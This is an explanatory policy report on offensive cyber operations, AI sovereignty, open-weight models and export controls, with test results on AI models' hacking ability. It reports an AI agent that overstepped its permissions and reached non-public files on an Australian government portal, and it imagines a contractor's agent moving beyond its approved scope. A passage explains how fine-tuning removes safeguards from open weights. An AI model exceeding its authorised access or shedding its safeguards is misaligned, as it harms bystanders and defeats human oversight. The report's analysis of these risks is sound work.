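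Only private American companies can join. They must show technical skill and a record of successful cyber operations, pass security vetting, sign a contract with one of the two departments, and be re-evaluated at least once a year. The departments may also require a company to deposit $1 million or more, which it loses if it breaks the contract. In *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, the lawyers Chertoff and Cooper (2026) expect defence contractors and small specialist hacking firms to apply more often than the victims of attacks. A victim can instead give its evidence to a participating company, which can use it to propose an operation.

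Companies may secretly enter a system to collect information (a surveillance operation) or manipulate, disrupt or destroy data, networks or computer-controlled equipment (an effects operation). The directors can't approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law.

The target must be a foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against Americans or American interests. The directors must review each proposal and approve it in writing before the company acts. They must also write procedures that let other agencies, including the spy agencies and the Pentagon, check whether an operation would interfere with their own.

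The memorandum says much less about liability. It relies on an exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for lawful investigative, protective and intelligence work by law enforcement agencies, but Chertoff notes that no court has tested that exemption. The memorandum offers no protection against state computer-crime laws, foreign laws or civil suits, and Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack?* points out that companies have no protection from liability if they damage a bystander's property. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* asks whether the companies will count as agents of the government, which would bind them to the constitutional limits on searches.

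The directors had until 11 October to write the procedures, but no public version seems to have appeared by early December. In mid-October, officials were still recruiting the programme's leaders and had not settled payment or legal protection, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### An attack on the wrong server

Coker's *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) reports that security practitioners warned about mistaken attribution as soon as the memorandum came out. Such mistakes are likely because criminals often work through computers they have taken over from innocent owners. Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Authorizes Private Sector to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* also raises this danger.

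Suppose a gang steals patient records from a chain of clinics in Ohio and stores them on a server in Portugal. The clinics pass their network logs to a participating company, which wrongly concludes that the gang owns the server. The server belongs to a Portuguese haulage firm that uses it to schedule lorries, and the gang has hacked that firm too.

The company proposes to wipe the stolen records and disable the server. It could have asked to conduct surveillance first, which would probably have revealed the scheduling software, but the memorandum does not require that order. Officials then check that the target is a foreign criminal group and that no American agency is already working inside the server. If they rely on the company's logs, they will repeat its mistake. The memorandum's public text does not require them to ask the Portuguese police. Both directors agree, one signs the approval,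 and the company disables the server, leaving the lorries idle for three days.

When the company learns the truth, it may have no duty to report it. The memorandum requires a company to stop and notify the center when it finds activity "exceeding the parameters and restrictions" of an approved operation, but here the company did exactly what the directors had approved. The examples in that clause all involve American people or computers. Because they are only examples, the procedures could also cover foreign bystanders and faulty approvals, but the memorandum does not require this. Nor does anyone have to tell the haulage firm who disabled its server.

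The firm whose lorries stood idle would find it hard to recover its losses. The contractor kept to its contract, so it would not lose its deposit. Chertoff explains that, under a recent Supreme Court decision, contractors can't claim the government's immunity for conduct that the government did not order or authorise. A contractor that followed a mistaken order is therefore in a stronger position than one that ignored a correct order, even though the victim's loss is the same. Suing the US government would probably fail too, because the main statute that allows negligence claims against it excludes harm suffered abroad. Portuguese prosecutors could charge the contractor's staff, but that would not pay for the idle lorries. If the US government promised to compensate foreign bystanders, that would solve most of this problem and give the directors a reason to check the evidence carefully.

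An AI agent could make the mistake worse. If the company's agent moved from the server to the computers of the haulage firm's customers, it would clearly exceed the approval and trigger the duty to stop and report. Chertoff warns that an agent which bypasses its limits is by definition outside government supervision, so the company could be liable for what it does. But as the Hugging Face attack showed, an agent can do a lot of damage before the people running it find out.

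### Escalation and responsibility

The most dangerous mistake would be to attack a foreign government after mistaking it for a gang. The memorandum excludes only a group that is an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, and officials are to assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This is looser than CSIS's account, which says the memorandum expressly forbids companies to go after groups associated with a state. A Russian gang that sometimes works for an intelligence service would therefore be a permitted target.

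This presumption is meant to avoid delay. CSIS notes that criminals and states overlap in Russia, China and North Korea, and that telling them apart could take months, by which time the chance to act may have gone. But the presumption also makes an attack on a gang easier to approve when officials know less about who protects it. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* warns that a company which hits a state-linked gang could become the target of a state-backed campaign, and that American companies outside the programme could suffer too. CSIS suggests that the government draw up a list of approved targets, share the intelligence behind it, and start with a pilot project, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. Limiting the programme to a pilot would be sensible while nobody knows how often the reviewers make mistakes.

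The United States could not easily disown an operation that went wrong. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which governments and courts widely rely on, a state is responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. The memorandum says companies will act only on the government's behalf and under its supervision. If Portugal found out who had attacked the server, it would at least know which government to complain to. Other governments may copy the scheme. Volz notes that Chinese and Russian spy agencies have long used private hackers, and American prosecutors have charged some of the Chinese ones. China could now describe its own contractors in much the same terms as the memorandum.

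### Microsoft in Ukraine and Baldoni's limits

Supporters of cooperation often cite Microsoft's work for Ukraine, which involved no hacking back. Hours before the Russian invasion in February 2022, the company detected destructive malware aimed at Ukrainian networks. It alerted the Ukrainian government and within three hours had updated its antivirus service to recognise it. A week earlier, Ukraine's parliament had changed the law to let the government keep its data in commercial clouds, and Microsoft and others helped move the data abroad. The move came just in time, as Russia fired a missile at a government data centre early in the war.

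No government could have updated so many computers so quickly. But Microsoft was protecting its own customers, with their consent, on systems it ran. Its success is good evidence for letting companies defend such systems, but little evidence on whether they should enter other people's. It also depended on the company's willingness to help. Later that year, Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Ukraine had the legal authority to defend itself, but Musk controlled the equipment and refused.

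Roberto Baldoni's proposal in *Fighting AI with AI* (2026) fits the Ukrainian case. Baldoni, the first head of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, argues that governments should decide in advance when a company may act without asking permission. He would limit the company to narrow, reversible measures on systems it controls, such as cancelling an AI agent's access, isolating the machines it runs on or suspending it. Public authorities should take charge of anything that goes further, and entering a system in another country should always require government approval.

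Baldoni's rule suits fast-moving attacks, because nobody can wait for two directors to sign a form while an agent moves through a network. It also makes mistakes easier to undo. A cloud company that wrongly suspends a customer's agent can restart it, whereas the American company in Portugal could not have restored data it had wiped. Baldoni welcomes the memorandum because it keeps authority in public hands, but the memorandum also lets companies destroy data and equipment, which goes well beyond reversible measures. His approach would not have recovered the clinics' records either. Someone would have had to persuade the Portuguese police or the server's host to act, which is slower but would probably have revealed whose server it was.

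### Company hackers in wartime

War adds a danger for the companies' own staff. Under the law of war, an army may not attack civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and hacking an enemy's military systems can count as taking part. The computers they use can also become lawful targets. If the enemy captures civilians who fight, it can prosecute them even for acts that would be lawful for a soldier.

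In October 2023, after volunteers on both sides had joined the cyber conflict over Ukraine, two advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross published eight rules for civilian hackers. They drew the rules from existing law:

1. Do not attack civilian objects.
2. Do not use malware that spreads by itself and damages military and civilian systems alike.
3. When attacking a military target, do everything feasible to limit the effects on civilians.
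4. Leave medical and humanitarian facilities alone.
5. Leave alone anything that people need to survive, and anything, such as a dam, that could release dangerous forces.
6. Do not threaten violence to terrorise civilians.
7. Do not encourage others to break the law of war.
8. Follow these rules even if the enemy does not.

The second rule for civilian hackers would forbid another cyberattack like NotPetya. The advisers also listed four duties for states: they must answer for hackers they direct, not encourage hackers to break the law, try to prevent violations by hackers on their territory, and prosecute war crimes. Civilian hackers who join the fight lose their protection from attack, even if they follow the rules.

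The August memorandum is about crime, so the law of war will seldom apply to it. But the administration's cyber strategy of March 2026 already envisaged companies helping against military and intelligence adversaries, according to *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay, 2026). The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would go further. It would let companies work for Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, in a trial from March 2027 to the end of 2030, according to Segye Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper citing Bloomberg. The companies could break into systems that the military wants to target, but could not disrupt or destroy them. That limit would do little to protect their staff, because an enemy could reasonably treat someone who breaks in to enable an attack as part of it.

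## The case for wide access and national self-reliance

Only American companies can join the White House's hacking programme, and all eleven partners Anthropic named for Mythos Preview were American. A power company in Toronto or a hospital in Lyon faces the same attackers but has no say in who gets the best tools. Supporters of wide access argue that neither one government nor a few firms should be able to switch off technology that other countries rely on. They want more countries to run models on their own machines and more developers to release models for anyone to download.

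Woodward and Rogoyski, both of the University of Surrey, set out the argument in three steps in August 2026. The first is that frontier models are becoming part of national cyber defence. In July 2025 Google's agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about it, and Google's warning came early enough for a patch to stop them from exploiting it. A country will fall behind if its enemies have such tools and its defenders do not.

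Second, the country that produces a model can withdraw it within days. The June 2026 directive bound Anthropic itself, so customers lost the two models on every cloud platform at once. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that some close allies were already using Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems.

Third, most states can't train a replacement. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI programme, draws about five megawatts. Older models quickly become cheaper to reproduce, and one that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost less than ten million in 2026. A determined state can therefore always build an older model, but its enemies may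 be using a newer one.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that states should secure access to frontier models and prepare fallbacks, but leave the race to train them to others. They also concede that the danger is mostly in the future, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings. A poor country would almost certainly gain more security today by fixing those failings than by training a model.

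### How control of a hub becomes power

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how a government can turn other countries' dependence into power. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers want to connect where others already are. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut a rival off from it (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect").

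Governments have used SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks rely on to arrange international payments, both to monitor payments and to cut banks off. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funding. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the EU.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe the June directive as a government closing a chokepoint. Frontier AI also makes surveillance possible, because a closed model's developer receives every question on its own servers. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* cites a warning from the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, that American authorities can demand data that American cloud companies store in Britain. A ministry that sends its code to a foreign model to check for flaws may reveal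 those flaws to a foreign government.

A payment network is harder to leave than an AI model. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a hospital can change its AI model regardless of what other hospitals use, provided it can find another that is good enough. A government's power over AI therefore depends on how far ahead its companies are, and each time it cuts others off, it gives them another reason to find a different supplier.

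### GPS and Galileo

Woodward and Rogoyski consider satellite navigation the closest precedent. The American military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) and let civilians use it for free. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe responded by building Galileo, Russia revived its own system, GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. Together they spent tens of billions of dollars duplicating GPS.

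Most of the countries behind Galileo were American allies in NATO. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a promise of access never fully reassures a country that depends on it. They think promises of access to AI will be even less convincing, because a private company also answers to its shareholders and creditors.

But the comparison makes self-reliance look easier than it is. A navigation satellite does the same job for a decade or more, so Europe could start late and still build a system as useful as GPS. A European frontier model could fall behind within months of its release, and catching up would cost more each year.

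### The reaction of allied leaders

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France three days after the directive. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify". He added, "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

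French president Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was milder, praising American efforts to make developers act responsibly and saying both sides would gain if Europe could use the best models (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Uljan Sharka, who runs the rival Italian developer Domyn, had some sympathy for Trump. He said Anthropic's own claims about its models had forced the administration to act, according to The National (2026).

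The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give chosen countries or companies access to advanced American models, but it is unclear whether they agreed on one. Macron also promised more money for French AI. The Conversation puts the new funding at €655 million, on top of about €2.5 billion since 2018. That could pay for a good deal of research and computing, but the new money is far less than one frontier cluster costs.

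### What a middle-sized country can do

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several kinds of protection. They don't estimate the cost of a treaty, but they note that the producing country may ask for political concessions in return. The dollar figures below are their rough estimates, and the euro figure is the EU's target for its own programme.

| Option | Cost | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
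| Guaranteed access by treaty | No estimate; perhaps political concessions | The producing country can break its promise |
| Running models on the country's own machines | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Imported chips, and the supply of new models |
| Open-weight models as insurance | Under $10 million to adapt one to a language or field, besides the machines | Older or weaker models, with safeguards that users can remove |
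| Pooled regional capacity | €200 billion in public and private money | Imported chips, and disputes between members |

A treaty could require the producing country to publish its criteria for cutting off access, consult allies before any cutoff, exempt their defenders, and provide a remedy if it breaks the agreement. Governments already make similar arrangements for fuel and military supplies. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, suggests giving trusted allies priority access, or reserving the strongest models for security agencies and vetted defenders.

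Britain's experience shows how fragile an informal arrangement is. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American officials had judged them secure. This stopped AISI from testing the models before release, even though it works closely with its American counterpart. The administration reversed the policy in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

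A promise of access to AI is more reliable if the country making it would also lose something by breaking it. The Netherlands has ASML, whose machines every maker of advanced chips needs, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Few other countries have comparable leverage. The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* expresses doubt that Australia's minerals and data centres would oblige anyone to share a frontier model.

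Allies may also give up leverage without getting much back. On 15 November, Australia, Britain, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and others signed a declaration with the United States on protecting AI supply chains from theft and hostile buyers. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) mentions no promise of access to American models in return. The Emirates had earlier accepted limits on cooperation with China as part of their AI partnership with the United States. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that even full alignment with a superpower does not guarantee access to its best models in a crisis.

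**Running models on domestic machines** better protects a country against a sudden order to cut off access, because a foreign company can't switch off weights stored on machines it doesn't control. But it takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than one AI chip can hold, and Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to practise switching critical work to such a system regularly, as a hospital tests its backup generator.

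Self-reliance of this kind still requires foreign hardware. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, found that about 70 per cent of national AI projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one. It concluded that these projects mostly shift a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another. This still helps in an emergency, because chips a country already owns should keep working after an export ban, while a cloud provider can cut off service the same day.

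**Pooling resources** lets countries afford more than they could alone. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each, but Colossus 2, the largest data centre of Musk's AI company, has some 550,000. European industry also pays about twice as much for electricity as American industry. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that middle powers can keep a real choice of technology if they work together.

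Partners can also shut one another out. Britain helped to build the Galileo satellite navigation system but lost access to its encrypted government signal after leaving the EU. A shared AI system would need rules on what a departing member may keep, and a copy of the model's weights would be the obvious request.

Countries that work together may gain bargaining power before they build anything. In autumn 2026, twenty countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, jointly called for measures to control frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called for coalitions to build AI as well as govern it.

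### The case for open weights

Without open-weight models, most countries would have little AI to run on their own machines. In July 2026, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, a group of companies including Meta, the French developer Mistral, Microsoft and Nvidia published a joint defence of open weights. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it makes two main arguments. The first is that defenders need models about as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. The second is that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect.

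The June cut-off is good evidence for the point about failure. The claim about inspection is only partly right. Researchers who have the weights can test a model in ways its developer might not allow, but they can't see directly from the weights what the developer trained it on or whether someone has hidden a backdoor in it.

A second group, the Little Tech Association, wrote to the administration on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. It wanted safeguards to depend on what a model can do, who uses it and how, not on whether its weights are public. It also distinguished between a service run by a Chinese company and a Chinese model that an American company runs on its own machines. Only the service lets the Chinese company keep control or see the user's data.

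The signatories have commercial reasons to favour open models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run one, Microsoft rents out computing power, and Mistral appeals to customers who want a European supplier. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which were warning Washington about Chinese open-weight models that same week, sell closed models that compete with them. Since both sides have a commercial interest, readers have to judge the arguments on their merits.

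### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that discovers a dangerous fault in a closed model can fix it for every user or switch the model off. If Fable 5 had been open-weight, Lutnick's letter would have come three days too late to stop foreign intelligence services and criminals from copying it. Nobody can take open weights back, so a power company in Toronto and a ransomware gang can both rely on them.

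Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards. A developer adjusts a model's weights to train it to refuse harmful requests, and a new owner can adjust them again by training it on examples of it complying. The developer's filters and account checks run on its own servers, so they don't come with the download. An attacker might not need to remove much from Kimi K3, since AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

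Supporters reply that withholding a model's weights does not stop attackers from using it. The spies of 2025 used ordinary Anthropic accounts. The Little Tech Association adds that models as large as Kimi K3 need so much hardware that most people will use them through cloud companies, which can keep logs and limit suspicious use. Such monitoring is a better safeguard against small criminals than against a hostile state with its own data centre. Reliance on cloud companies also weakens the case for open weights as insurance, because a country that needs a foreign company to run its fallback model can still lose access to it.

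One compromise would be to test models before release and keep the weights of the most dangerous ones private. Dependent countries could still fall back on models with public weights, but those would lack the abilities that made the most dangerous models worth restricting.

### If China stops supplying

Many countries would have to rely on Chinese models for this insurance. Fortune (2026) reports that these models are popular in developing countries because they offer good performance for the price, and quotes an analyst who thought the American cut-off would help China. But China could cut off foreign access too. In July, The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* reported that Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting foreign access to China's best models, both closed and open-weight.

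The officials had not decided anything at that point. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* says the options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Observers had been predicting since January 2025 that China would close its models, but the releases continued, and in July Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source" (Webster 2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3's full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

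A government can protect itself against a change of policy in Beijing by keeping its own copies of Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend this because Washington might also restrict Chinese models, which would leave an American ally without either American or Chinese supply. Stored copies do not improve, however. After a year without new releases, a government could still use them to sort alerts and check code, but attackers would have much better models. A steady supply from Mistral or another developer outside the two leading countries would therefore be worth paying for, even if its models were somewhat weaker.

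### Other people's agents

A country with its own AI models is still exposed to mistakes elsewhere. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent doing research exceeded its permissions, entered an Australian government portal for health statistics, and reached non-public files. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026). An Australian model might have found the portal's weakness first, but it would not have given Australia control over how OpenAI tests its agents.

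Australia responded on 10 November by announcing plans for mandatory safety standards, enforced by a new regulator, for any developer of the most powerful models that wants to operate in its market. This approach relies on Australia's power as a customer, so it works only while developers value the market more than they dislike the rules. A country that badly needs their models will find it hard to threaten to exclude them.

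## Whether cyber tools and AI models can be kept from spreading

Government orders, licences, treaties and company policies all depend on the people who are allowed to have a capability keeping it from everyone else. But a thief may copy it, as happened with EternalBlue, someone else may build it independently, or its maker may publish it. Australia, for example, can threaten to shut a developer out of its market, but that threat won't deter a criminal who has already downloaded the developer's model.

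### Why cyberweapons resist arms control

Arms control usually depends on counting weapons and watching their owners destroy them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to declare their stockpiles and the plants that made them. By 2023 they had destroyed everything they had declared, and inspectors had verified the destruction.

The security researcher Kenneth Geers considered in 2010 whether a convention on cyberweapons could follow this example. Heimgartner's student thesis, *Corporate Liability in the Production and Sale of Cyber Weapons*, summarises his argument. Some parts would transfer easily, such as technical help for members, because many countries already have computer emergency response teams that could provide it. A requirement to destroy weapons would not carry over, because an official could delete an exploit in front of an inspector and keep another copy, and no search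 could show that the deleted copy was the last.

Cyberweapons also share code with defensive tools. In 2011 the French programmer Benjamin Delpy released Mimikatz, a program that reads passwords from the memory of a Windows computer, to show that Windows stored them unsafely. Professional security testers still use it to check their clients' networks. NotPetya's makers used the same technique to collect passwords that helped their attack spread. A ban on Mimikatz would have taken the tool from testers, but an intelligence service could have written its own version.

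Inspection would not work either, because a zero-day loses its value once a rival knows of it. The inspector's government could report the flaw to the product's maker, or keep it secret and use the exploit itself.

### American controls on encryption

Until 1996, the US government listed strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed the State Department's approval to sell it abroad. They could export weaker products, typically with 40-bit keys, much more easily. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible values, and a fast enough group of computers can try them all. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a version with 128-bit keys to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In August 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez used about 120 computers to find a key from the foreign version in eight days.

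Strong encryption had already spread abroad by then. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and other people soon copied it across borders. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case in January 1996. The controls did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and rebuilt the software without breaking American law.

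Companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors who faced no such limits. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the controls on source code violated free speech, although it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. The government gave up most of the controls in January 2000.

US export controls on encryption did have an effect for most of a decade. Few people abroad sought out PGP, and most used the weaker encryption that came with their browser, which presumably made work easier for US intelligence agencies. But the controls hindered careful criminals and foreign governments least, because those groups had the most reason to find something stronger. The controls also left a weakness that outlasted them. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the deliberately weakened export keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using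 them.

### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on lists of arms and sensitive technology to control, each under its own law. In December 2013, its 41 members added tools for intrusion software to the lists. European companies such as Hacking Team and Gamma had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, and the members wanted such sales to require a licence.

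The drafters restricted the products that create, deliver and control intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They deliberately left out the software itself, because it might be on the phone of a victim who crosses a border. Security researchers worried most about the clause on technology, because the explanations they send to product makers are also technology for developing intrusion software. A researcher who finds a flaw usually writes an exploit to prove that the flaw is real, then sends it to the product's maker with an explanation of how it works.

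In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required a licence to export certain cyber tools to any country except Canada. A researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German router might have needed a licence before telling the manufacturer, and anyone else who had found the flaw could have kept exploiting it in the meantime. Google said it would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, partly because its own engineers discuss flaws across borders. That autumn HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers win prizes for showing flaws to manufacturers, because it could not be sure of complying with the new export controls.

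The department abandoned the draft, and the United States asked the other members to change the text. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to report vulnerabilities or respond to an attack. The American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the members agreed to the original control.

Export controls have hurt some spyware companies. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group, which sold Gamma's spyware, with supplying Turkey without a licence. The business was already insolvent by then. But Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and its government licensed NSO Group's exports. Export controls can stop a sale that the seller's government opposes, but governments often approve of spyware sales.

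### What chips change

Unlike cyberweapons and encryption programs, frontier models take tens of thousands of specialised chips to train. A government can restrict access to those chips even if it can't stop knowledge of how to build the models from spreading.

The finished weights are much easier to move than the chips, though they are larger files than an exploit. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes would take more than six hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection, which gives alert security staff a chance to notice the transfer.

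The Biden administration tried to control both weights and chips in January 2025, in its last days in office. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. It also required a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for certain trusted countries and companies. Its limits on models applied only to the weights, while the June 2026 directive also stopped foreigners from using a model on Anthropic's servers.

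The Diffusion Rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, because guarding a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. The control on weights would therefore have covered fewer models as open-weight developers caught up.

In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule burdened American companies and insulted friendly countries by putting them in a lower tier. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the rule, including its control on weights, in November 2026, according to National Law Review (2026).

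The same document introduced a control on chips. American rules already restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in data centres elsewhere. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries.

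To work out a chip's total processing performance, BIS multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 = 15,840

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758

The threshold is therefore roughly 750 H100s, less than one per cent of a frontier cluster of 100,000 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, the rate in the earlier example of an inspected data centre, 758 chips would take about ten and a half years to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations. No developer would wait that long, so the rule should catch a frontier training run long before it finishes. A developer could try to split the run between smaller sites, but the rule adds together data centres that share workloads.

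The threshold restricts running a finished model much less than training one. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips for Kimi K3, so 750 H100s might run about eleven copies at once, each serving many users. A company that rented just under the limit could not train a frontier model with those chips, but it could use someone else's model to run many attacks.

Enforcement depends on data centres knowing their customers. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that if a foreign data centre refuses to give enough information about its customers, BIS will presume that the chip supplier knew a licence was needed. Data centres already serving restricted companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will judge applications case by case and has not said what factors it will weigh, so it could refuse nearly all of them or approve them routinely.

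The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials think buyers are more likely to pass them on. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and says some of those chips may have reached China. Although chips can be counted, the paperwork may not show where they are.

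### How far behind open-weight models are

Chip controls can slow the spread of AI only if the developers they restrict fall behind or stay behind. Researchers measure the lag by comparing the release dates of an open-weight model and a closed model that performed about as well in tests.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks. It found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the frontier. The lag had been six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The American testers at CAISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to a closed model released four months earlier.

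Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares it with closed models on an index that combines several hacking tests. CAISI estimated a shorter lag for the model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Barry's analysis, has also measured the lag in general ability.

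| Reported by | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| The Straits Times, citing CAISI's parent agency | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking, on a combined index | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | The best since January 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |

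The estimates differ because the tests differ, but all are well under a year. They probably understate how far ahead the leading companies are, because a closed developer may use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not adjust its set-up to get their best performance.

The Chinese companies behind these results trained their own models and chose to release them. Nobody needed to steal a closed model's weights, which developers rarely publish by accident. American restrictions on closed models can't prevent such releases. Even the White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly leaves out open-weight ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

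It is unclear how much American chip controls have contributed to Chinese developers' lag. The developers might have caught up completely if they could have bought as many chips as they wanted, or they might be behind for other reasons, such as having less money or starting later. They can also learn from whatever the leaders publish, which helps them catch up.

### Kimi K3 and the models that followed

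The best public test of a single open-weight model is the assessment of Kimi K3 that Britain's AISI and America's CAISI published in July 2026. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, and reached step 17 on average. The strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts.

The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The test gives a model a known flaw and scores how far it gets towards a working exploit. The scale runs from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which means running any instructions on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20.

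An attacker can try more than once, so a one-in-ten success rate understates the danger. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten has about a 65 per cent chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Reaching 90 per cent would take 22 attempts, or two with a model that succeeds seven times in ten. AISI estimated that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so 22 attempts would cost about $1,000, which a criminal gang could easily afford.

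The calculation is a rough guide. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 per cent. Attempts on the same network may all fail for the same reason, so trying again might not help. The simulated network also had no defenders. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the National Cyber Security Centre found in March that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. A real company might therefore respond after the first failed attempt.

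But the comparison with closed models also understates how useful Kimi K3 is to criminals, because the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards. A criminal would be choosing between Kimi K3 and a better model that often refuses to help.

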